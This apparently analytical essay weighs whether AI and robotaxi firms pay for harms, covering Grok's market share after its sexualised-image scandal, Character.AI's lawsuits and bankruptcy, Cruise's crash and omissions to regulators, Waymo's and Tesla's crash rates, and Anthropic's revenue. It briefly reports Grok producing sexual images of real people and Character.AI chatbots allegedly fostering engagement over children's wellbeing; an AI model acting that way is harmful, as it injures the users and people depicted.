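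Grok's share of the US market rose that month from 14% to 17.8%, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). The report also lists ChatGPT at 52.9% and Google's Gemini at 29.4%, which brings the total to 100% without Claude, Copilot or any other app. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), a brief from Apptopia, the firm that supplied the data, reports shares of daily app users of 15.2% for Grok, 45.3% for ChatGPT and 25.2% for Gemini. Dividing each of these by their total of 85.7% reproduces the Reuters figures almost exactly, so 17.8% seems to be Grok's share among the three largest apps and 15.2% its share of the whole market.

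| Grok's US share | All chatbot apps | Three largest apps only |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| December 2025 | 12.0% | 14% |
| January 2026 | 15.2% | 17.8% |

Grok gained ground on both measures in the month of the scandal, but most of its growth came earlier. It gained 13.6 points in the whole market over the year, including 10.4 before January, at an average of just under one point a month. The January gain of 3.2 points was more than three times that pace, so something unusual probably helped. Even if the scandal explained the entire January gain, it would account for less than a quarter of the year's rise.

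### Why downloads rose and then fell

Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* that daily downloads of the Grok app rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January, just as news of the images broke. Monthly downloads then fell from over 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April.

Publicity is the obvious explanation for the peak, but it wouldn't explain why downloads then seem to have fallen below their earlier level. April's total works out at about 277,000 a day, little more than half the late December rate. The comparison is rough, because late December may have been unusually busy (the image tools had just opened to everyone) and the two figures may come from different counts.

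The feature itself probably attracted people too. An xAI executive told staff in February that users had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, compared with the 1 billion Google had reported for its Nano Banana tool. Nobody outside the company knows how many of xAI's were sexual. Gemini's downloads had also soared when Google released Nano Banana, so an image generator can attract many users without letting them undress people in photos. xAI might therefore have gained much of its January growth by releasing the same tool with better safeguards, perhaps a little later. The lead it would have lost by waiting may have been worth little.

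Kantrowitz also notes that 82% of Grok's weekly users were men and that the company built features for them, including an animated companion that would take part in sexual fantasies. I would expect such features to attract men, but the 82% figure is weak evidence that they caused the growth, because men also made up 77.8% of Claude's users.

An analyst quoted by Reuters thought promotion on X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. X put Grok on its navigation bar and bundled better access with some subscriptions. This explanation fits the long rise during 2025 better than the jump in January.

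Two later changes could explain why downloads fell so far. After the backlash, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying users, so people who wanted to do it for free had less reason to download Grok. However, Reuters found in February that although Grok's account on X no longer produced such images, the separate chatbot still did. Rivals were also doing well by then, especially Claude after the Pentagon dispute, so people looking for a new assistant had a heavily publicised alternative.

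Monthly totals can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know whether downloads fell faster in countries where free users had relied most on the image tools. Downloads also count only new installations, so the fall doesn't show that existing users left. The data do show that the scandal drove away too few people in its first month to stop Grok growing.

Investors had no obvious objection either. In early February, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. But Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

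### Bans came in weeks, lawsuits in months

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January 2026, and other countries opened or widened investigations. On 23 November 2026, about eleven months after xAI opened the tools to everyone, Virginia and Oregon filed the first US state lawsuits that target the rollout as a breach of consumer protection law. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes both lawsuits.

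Virginia alleges that the weak safeguards were deliberate, calling them "not a failure but a feature". It says the companies removed standard protections to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. The state cites Grok's published instructions, under which the model was to "assume good intent" and words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was under age. It also says that limiting the tools to paying customers "simply made that generation profitable", and that X misled the public in January about its fixes.

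The company, which has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on its services. It says it closes accounts, notifies the police and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of abusing the platform.

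If Virginia is right, Grok differs from the cases at Google and OpenAI because its fault was part of the attraction. Those companies released products with faults they did not want, whereas fixing Grok's before launch would have lost the company some of the users it hoped to win. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people used the chatbot each month by the end of the year. A team that small could reflect either a deliberate choice or neglect. According to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle links to, French prosecutors suspect, but have not proved, that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's market value.

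Penalties would have to be very large to matter to a company of xAI's size. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so a court would have to find a million violations for the total to reach 1% of xAI's $250 billion valuation. Oregon and other states could add to that total, and a court order to change the product might cost more than the fines.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission was still investigating whether X had done so for Grok. The law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar gap in company filings, which rarely covered harm to outsiders.

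An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the same week, almost a year after the images flooded X. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban was the best response and argues that regulators should first enforce existing law. I think how quickly regulators act affects the next company's incentives at least as much as which law they apply. In the spring of 2026, a developer deciding whether to copy Grok's approach could see that usage had grown and that no fine had followed.

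### Character.AI's early lead

Character.AI was an early leader in AI companions, though Replika had offered them years earlier. It described itself to the bankruptcy court as a "first in kind" entertainment platform. It opened to the public in 2022 and a year later raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Character.AI reported 163 million users in a footnote to a court filing, a figure that covers everyone who had ever used the service (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). Elsewhere in the same set of filings, the company refers to "tens of millions" of users, which is probably closer to the number still active.

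Garcia (2025), whose teenage son had died, also told a US Senate committee that users reportedly averaged more than two hours a day on the app. A complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the characters put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. The plaintiffs therefore object to much the same absorbing quality that gave the company its lead. A less engaging companion might have been safer for a lonely teenager but would probably have had fewer users.

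In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* puts the deal at $2.7 billion. Character.AI remained a separate company but began to shift from building its own models to adapting free ones.

Garcia sued Character.AI and Google two months later. Other families followed, and Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reports three more complaints against both companies in September 2025. That autumn, about three years after opening to the public, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Roughly a tenth of its 21 million US accounts belonged to people who had given an age under 18, and the true share may be higher because children can lie about their age.

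Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

### How far did the lawsuits cause the bankruptcy?

Character.AI explained its bankruptcy slightly differently in public and in court. In the public announcement, its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). In court, the company listed its high costs first and said "potential litigation related liabilities" had added to them. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

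Character.AI's accounts support that. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects figures that Koebler took from Adams's declaration to the court. Computing power cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million in 2025, while revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. If the company had only 20 million users in its best month for revenue, each brought in about 27 cents that month.

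By a rough calculation, the direct costs of the lawsuits explain only part of Character.AI's losses. From January to August 2026, the company spent an average of about $9.5 million a month on computing power and pay, $4.2 million more than it earned in its best month ever. As of August it was losing $8–9 million a month, so its other expenses, including legal bills, can't have been much more than $5 million a month. Without any legal bills, it would still have lost at least $4 million a month.

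The deaths don't seem to have deterred advertisers. Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) reports that advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months. Character.AI introduced adverts only in mid-2025, when families were already suing it.

But the lawsuits also did indirect damage. Character.AI was losing money every month and needed outside funding, and the legal risk scared off potential buyers. Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026) reports that the company's own banker blamed the "litigation and regulatory overhang". Many employees also left because they doubted the company would last.

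OpenAI loses far more money than Character.AI and also faces wrongful-death lawsuits, yet investors sharply raised its valuation in 2025. Such lawsuits evidently don't keep investors away from a company with fast-growing revenue. They seem to have hurt Character.AI much more because it had little revenue and had lost its founders. I suspect Character.AI would have needed a rescue anyway, and that the lawsuits made one much harder to find.

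### The gains came first

Character.AI's founders and early investors had already been paid by the time it collapsed. Google's $2.7 billion reportedly bought out the early investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. On those terms, someone who invested $10 million at the 2023 valuation would have got back about $25 million, before any family had sued. One of the September 2025 complaints alleges that the app's makers "walked away a billion dollars richer".

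Character.AI's remaining business was worth far less in 2026. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, its brand and its models at auction. Its bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The two bids total about 2% of what Google had paid two years earlier.

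Delay alone reduces the present value of a cost only somewhat. At a discount rate of 15% a year, a $1 billion bill due in four years is equivalent to $572 million today, which is still a strong reason for care. In the break-even rule, *L* is the firm's loss, but the people who decide when to launch care about their own loss, and an owner who sells after two years may avoid the whole bill.

A well-informed buyer could correct this by paying less for a company likely to face lawsuits, so that the founders bear the cost in advance. That works only if the buyer takes on the liability. Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders without buying the company, which left Character.AI responsible for its own product, but the families sued Google as well.

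Others paid part of the later costs. Insurers reimbursed Character.AI for some legal settlements, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026). Families with open cases have to wait because a bankruptcy filing freezes most lawsuits against the company, and they may collect less. Character.AI had $59.4 million in cash when it filed, and the two sales would add at most $45 million in cash. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it also had more than $50 million in debt. The company was still losing money, and a few large verdicts could use up whatever is left.

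The new owner should avoid most of this liability. According to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. If the judge agrees, the families could not normally sue the buyer for harm the app caused under its previous owner.

Forty-two state attorneys general have objected to the terms of the sale, mainly because the buyer would receive users' private conversations. They want the buyer to keep the privacy promises Character.AI made. The company replies in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer needs the data to keep the service running and will not receive the accounts of under-18s. The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

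### What a rich parent changes

xAI was losing money too when the image scandal broke, but within weeks it belonged to a company valued at $1 trillion. Grok could therefore keep running while its lawyers dealt with the consequences. Character.AI had no parent to cover its losses, and ended up selling itself with 18 employees left.

A rich parent company also gives victims and governments a defendant with more money to recover. Virginia and Oregon have named SpaceX as a defendant, so the possible loss from Grok's images is much larger than it would have been for xAI alone. That should in principle make SpaceX more careful, but the effect depends on whether courts hold it responsible and award sums large enough to matter to a trillion-dollar company.

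Besides money, Grok had X to promote it and could answer work questions as well as entertain, while Character.AI depended on an audience that paid very little. Even a wealthy owner might have closed Character.AI once the losses became clear.

Disney benefited from arriving late. In 2025 it ordered Character.AI to remove Disney characters, complaining that the chatbots could be dangerous to children and were damaging Disney's reputation. A year later it hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees and bid for a permanent licence to some of the technology. Disney's $20 million is less than 1% of what Google paid, although Google also got the founders. The licence doesn't cover the app or the users' conversations.

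## Robotaxis: Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, also had a rich majority owner, General Motors (GM). But in October 2023 one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and 22 days later California suspended its driverless permits. Companies seem to lose little from most harm to people who, like this pedestrian, aren't their customers, but a regulator that can take robotaxis off the road can make such harm very expensive.

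In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver was not watching the road. Arizona barred Uber from testing there, and the company stopped its tests elsewhere for about nine months. Investors still put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit in 2019, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. At the end of 2020, Uber gave the unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The unit was expensive and far from earning a profit, so Uber might have given it up even without the crash.

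### Cruise gets ahead in San Francisco

Waymo, which began in 2009 as a Google project, pioneered driverless taxis and opened a service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. In San Francisco, however, Cruise moved faster. A robotaxi company there needs one permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). By the summer of 2023 Cruise could charge for driverless rides at night in parts of the city, while Waymo could charge only if a safety driver was in the car, according to CPUC (2023). On 10 August the commission let both companies charge for driverless rides at any hour. One commissioner conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

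Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023) reports that Cruise was then running 300 cars at night and 100 by day, and Waymo 250. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and the car's passenger was hurt. Cruise kept its permits, but Hull (2023) reports that the DMV halved its fleet while investigating this and other incidents.

### What Cruise left out

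On the night of 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her at 18.6 mph and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over. It drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath, according to a technical analysis described by Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries.

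Early news coverage blamed Cruise for the crash, although the human driver had caused it and fled. Cruise's managers focused on correcting that story. In January 2024 Cruise published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to investigate. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on the morning after the crash. Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video rather than explain what it showed. In three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

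That afternoon Cruise filed a crash report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. The agency required a written description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. A second report, ten days after the crash, also left it out. A CPUC analyst said in a declaration to the commission that a Cruise official had told her by phone that the car stopped immediately. Her colleague Dilgassa (2023) said the commission got the full video on 19 October, after it had asked Cruise for data.

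Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the same day as the incomplete report, which makes a planned cover-up hard to believe, but a bad internet connection can't explain an omission from a written report.

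### Separating the crash from the concealment

| Consequence for Cruise | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman, reportedly $8–12 million | Crash |
| Recall to update the cars' software, November 2023 | Crash |
| CPUC fine, $112,500 | Concealment |
| NHTSA fine, $1.5 million | Concealment |
| Criminal fine, $500,000 | Concealment |
| Suspension of driverless permits | Both |

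The CPUC fined Cruise the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Even so, the three fines total only $2.1 million, about as much as Cruise lost every seven hours in 2023.

The suspension did far more damage, and it is the hardest penalty to divide between the crash itself and Cruise's failure to disclose it fully. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both the unsafe performance of the vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound". Cruise kept its permits after the fire-engine collision, which gives that view some support. But the October crash was much worse, and officials who had not seen the full video learned of the dragging and the omission at the same time. The DMV might have suspended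 Cruise even if it had been honest, but honesty would probably have shortened the suspension, because Cruise had updated the software by November but took much longer to regain regulators' trust.

Permits can give a company a reason to hide a crash. Leaving the small fines aside, hiding one pays when

probability of discovery × probability of suspension after discovery < probability of suspension after an honest report.

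Suppose an honest report brings a 40% chance of suspension, and regulators always suspend a company they catch hiding a crash. Hiding the crash then makes suspension less likely if the chance of discovery is below 40%. Regulators can discourage concealment by making discovery more likely or by treating honest companies more leniently. Cruise had little chance of keeping its secret because there was a video of the crash and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging.

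### What GM spent

Cruise stopped all its driving in the United States after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut 900 of its 3,800 jobs (Autoblog, 2024). GM kept saying the robotaxis would return, so it came as a surprise when GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding them (Mathews, 2024).

General Motors' *Form 10-K* for 2024 lists Cruise's adjusted losses before interest and tax as $1.9 billion in 2022, $2.7 billion in 2023 and $1.7 billion in 2024, a total of $6.3 billion. GM also took a $0.5 billion charge for ending the robotaxi business, according to its *GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025). IoT World Today, a trade publication, puts GM's total spending on Cruise since 2016 at nearly $10 billion, though that figure is not from the filing.

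*GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (General Motors, 2024) attributes the decision to the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, not to the crash. GM expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year. The suspension surely contributed to the decision, since it kept Cruise from winning customers while Waymo grew. But Ford and Volkswagen had closed their self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable scandal.

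GM could have afforded to keep funding Cruise, but it evidently thought the money was better returned to shareholders. In December 2023, two months after the crash, it committed $10 billion to buying back its shares, and it spent another $7.1 billion on buybacks in 2024.

### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo enters a new area in stages. In Germany, it planned to map the streets and then test with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (Digital Journal, 2026). In February 2026, more than five years after opening near Phoenix, it was providing over 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. By late October it was operating in 15 US cities. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) also reports that Waymo raised $16 billion at that valuation in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Expansion has become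 much faster. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one expansion that took about a week.

Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026, its highest monthly figure there. Earlier that year, Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, and weekly rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 in April to 288,000 in July and August. They passed the old peak within two months of the cars' return to freeways. Pulling back part of the service did Waymo little harm, perhaps because no rival was ready to take its passengers.

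In 2025, Waymo's own researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. They took Waymo's crashes from its mandatory reports and the human crashes mainly from police records, adjusted for minor injuries that people never report. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. These results depend partly on that adjustment and on how well the streets match. The distance is also too short to show whether the cars kill fewer people, because human driving in the United States causes about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or fewer than one over the distance studied.

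Independent counts are harder to compare with human driving. Hubbard reports that Waymo had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from 291 collisions the quarter before. California counts any contact as a collision, however minor, but people rarely report a scratched bumper.

Waymo has had recalls too. It updated its software after two cars hit the same towed pickup truck, another hit a telephone pole, and several ran into gates and chains. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses, a problem NHTSA was already investigating. These recalls did little harm to Waymo's business, because it could send out new software and keep the cars in service.

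In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened another investigation, but Waymo had reported the crash promptly and kept its permits. Days later it announced the $16 billion investment. The contrast with Cruise suggests that a company can survive a pedestrian crash if it is open about what happened, though Waymo's crash was much less serious than Cruise's.

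### Tesla starts with monitors

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to watch the driving. Almost at once, videos showed the cars making mistakes, including one driving in the wrong lane, and NHTSA asked the company about them. Tesla's shares nevertheless rose about 8% on the first trading day after the launch. That added more than $80 billion to its value, about two-thirds of the value investors later put on all of Waymo. The overall market rose only about 1%, so investors apparently cared much more about Tesla's entry than about its early mistakes.

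Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 19 crashes with monitors aboard and 24 without them by the end of September. Motorhead criticizes Tesla but took these figures from the company's reports to NHTSA. The cars without monitors had covered nearly 2 million miles, less than Waymo's cars drive in California in a week.

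Twenty-four crashes in 2 million miles is 12 per million, twice Waymo's latest rate in California. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 18. Waymo's rate was about 10 in the previous quarter, so Tesla's record looks worse, but how much worse is very uncertain. The two companies also drive in different places and count crashes under different rules. NHTSA's rules leave out some minor contacts that California includes, which probably makes Tesla's rate look lower by comparison.

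Remote operators were steering Tesla's cars in five of the 43 crashes. In two of those five reports, Tesla disclosed the remote operator only in the written description, not in the field for the driver. Mandatory reports are useful for judging a company only if the company fills them in properly.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently fitted steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car met safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency began evaluating a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles by its estimate, of speeding in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026), but neither the audit nor the evaluation stopped the service.

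Tesla's Cybercab crashed eight times in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. The details are less alarming than the total. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened during driverless taxi work at no more than about 5 mph, and that the two that caused injuries happened in faster trials with a test driver aboard.

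Texas required no state permit for driverless cars when Tesla launched there. California requires one, and Tesla still can't offer paid driverless rides in the state, though Waymo and Amazon's Zoox can. A permit system can therefore reward the companies that qualify, because it keeps less proven rivals out of a large market.

### Does caution explain Waymo's lead?

Waymo's caution probably helped it keep its permits, but caution alone could not have been enough. Waymo started four years before Cruise, and Alphabet has been willing to lose money on it for much longer than GM was on Cruise. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Some of that loss came from other businesses, but few companies could pay for such a slow expansion.

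Money was not enough either. GM and Uber could have paid for more years of development but chose not to, while Waymo's owner was patient as well as rich.

Better technology may matter most, but it is hard to separate from caution. Years of testing with safety drivers gave Waymo data to improve its software, which made later expansion safer. Chance also mattered, because a human driver's car knocked the woman into the path of a Cruise car, and nobody can know how a Waymo car would have reacted.

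Waymo gave up little by expanding slowly because Cruise, its main rival in San Francisco, lost its permits before it could win most of the customers.

### Why California could act so quickly

California could stop Cruise within weeks because the company needed the state's permission to operate. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public, without first winning a lawsuit. A developer needs no such permit to release a language model in the United States, though some proposals from 2026 would change that. Cruise could also take its cars off the road, whereas a model can be impossible to withdraw once people have copied it, as they did with Meta's leaked Llama.

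Robotaxi companies must also report their crashes, including many that injure nobody. The counts of Waymo's and Tesla's collisions exist because of these rules. California and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced AI models to report some very serious incidents. But most chatbot failures fall outside those rules, and companies rarely report them voluntarily.

A road crash has an identifiable victim, a time and a place, and the car usually records it. Harm from a chatbot may build up over months of private conversation, and the company can dispute whether the chatbot caused it. Some AI harms do have easily identified victims, such as the women whose photographs Grok altered. But xAI had no permit for US states to suspend, so the states had to go to court, which took far longer.

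## Anthropic's delayed and restricted releases

Anthropic finished its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and needed no permit to release it, but kept it from the public until March 2023. In 2026 the company limited access to its strongest model and refused the Pentagon's terms of use, yet its revenue overtook OpenAI's. Supporters of safety delays can point to this record as a sign that caution is good for business. But much of the account comes from Anthropic, which benefits if customers and regulators see it as careful.

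### The chatbot that stayed private

Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the start-up had about 50 people and a new chatbot, Claude, that was far more powerful than anything its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seen. Amodei worried that releasing Claude would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so Anthropic kept testing it internally. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Perrigo wrote for Time, whose owner runs Salesforce, an investor in Anthropic.

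Amodei gave another account on a 2026 podcast, as reported by NDTV. He said Anthropic had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic felt free to release its own model once another company had started the race. Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, but the world had probably "gained a few months".

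The delay could have postponed the race by roughly three months at most. That estimate assumes Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT. A chatbot from a little-known company might have attracted less attention, in which case the delay gained less time. Waiting further, until March 2023, gave Anthropic more time for testing but could not prevent a race that ChatGPT had already started.

Claude may have influenced rivals even while Anthropic kept it private. Some observers have suggested that OpenAI released ChatGPT sooner because its employees had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This is conjecture, and one person who proposed it gave it a probability of only about 30%. Even if it is true, OpenAI still chose to release ChatGPT to everyone, and that public release set off the rush of investment.

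The commercial cost is just as uncertain. Perrigo thinks the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Anthropic, which had far less money than OpenAI, might have struggled to serve that many. Its chatbot could also have failed in public, as Meta's Galactica did that November. And Amodei has some reason to describe the sacrifice as large, because that makes the company look more principled.

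The delay earned Anthropic credibility among people who worry about AI safety, many of whom took it as a sign that the company would put safety ahead of money. That may have helped it hire researchers, though probably few business customers had heard of the delay.

### Overtaking OpenAI

Anthropic grew very quickly without leading the consumer market. Its growth is usually measured by run-rate revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. The first three figures below are from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, and the last is from Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

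| | Anthropic's run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion |
| Reported in November 2026 | $81 billion |

OpenAI's run rate had reached $40 billion when the July figure came out, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*. The two companies may measure revenue differently, but accounting differences would have to explain more than a third of Anthropic's figure to close the gap. Anthropic's actual sales also fit its run rate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, which would be $68 billion over a year, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

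Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). It sold the shares at $83, and they closed at just over $97 on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company was worth more than $2 trillion at the day's peak of $114.99 a share, which implies a value of roughly $1.7 trillion at the close.

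Investors paid this price for a company that can legally put safety ahead of their returns. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had warned in June that the company's legal form could lead some investors to discount the shares. They may have done so, but nobody knows what investors would have paid for an ordinary company with the same sales, and Anthropic still raised plenty of money.

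### Safety, coding or business customers?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". Anthropic's revenue supports that bet only if safety attracted its customers. They may instead have come because Claude was good at writing software, or because Anthropic focused on businesses while OpenAI served hundreds of millions of free users.

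Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, found some support for the safety explanation. A Salesforce manager said the company's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed for a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic, but independent safety tests supported the customers' view. Kahn also reported that many business customers thought it was harder to make Claude reveal company secrets or produce hate speech.

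Other buyers in Kahn's article seem to have chosen Claude for its performance. The design company Figma had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but it chose Claude to turn written instructions into working apps because of the quality of Claude's code. It kept using OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched parts of its office software to Claude because Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Both companies seem to have chosen the best model for each task, since a company worried mainly about safety would probably have moved more of its work to Claude.

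The timing also suggests that coding did more for Anthropic's sales than its reputation for safety. The company had that reputation by 2023, but its sales took off after it released Claude Code, a tool for software developers, in February 2025. It was on course to end that year with a run rate more than ten times its 2024 revenue. In February 2026 Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate revenue at $2.5 billion. That was a minority of the company's total, but it excludes revenue from companies such as Cursor, which buy access to Claude to run their own coding tools. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Claude had 54% of the business market for coding.

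Anthropic's revenue growth slowed when Claude's advantage in quality shrank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on several models that users disliked, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and customers' objections to how long Anthropic keeps their data. Anthropic's reputation for safety had not declined similarly that summer, so customers seem to respond more to how well the models work than to that reputation.

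The effect of focusing on businesses is harder to separate from that of coding, because most people who pay for coding tools use them for work. Selling to businesses clearly made Anthropic less dependent on having many users. Claude had only tens of millions of individual users in late 2025, but by September 2026 more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous year, according to Franzen. Amodei argues that this focus also makes safety easier, because a company that sells to businesses has less reason to make its chatbot addictive. Amazon also helped with distribution. It committed $8 billion to Anthropic and built Claude into its cloud service, the largest in the world, so many companies could buy Claude from a supplier they already had.

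The 2022 delay may even have pushed Anthropic towards its most profitable customers. Amodei told Kahn that the founders had no idea at first how they would make money. If Anthropic had won ChatGPT's audience, it might have spent the next few years serving those users. If the delay did raise revenue in this way, it did so largely by luck, and another company could not count on the same result.

Surveys and revenue figures do not show why customers chose Claude. In 2025 Menlo estimated that Anthropic had about a third of the whole business market, compared with 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google, but OpenAI disputes the figures. Anthropic and OpenAI had also given investors their revenue from customers who connect software directly to their models, and Anthropic led by only $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion. A better test would compare what Claude is used for in different industries. If safety matters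 most, Claude should do especially well with banks and hospitals, even for work that involves no coding.

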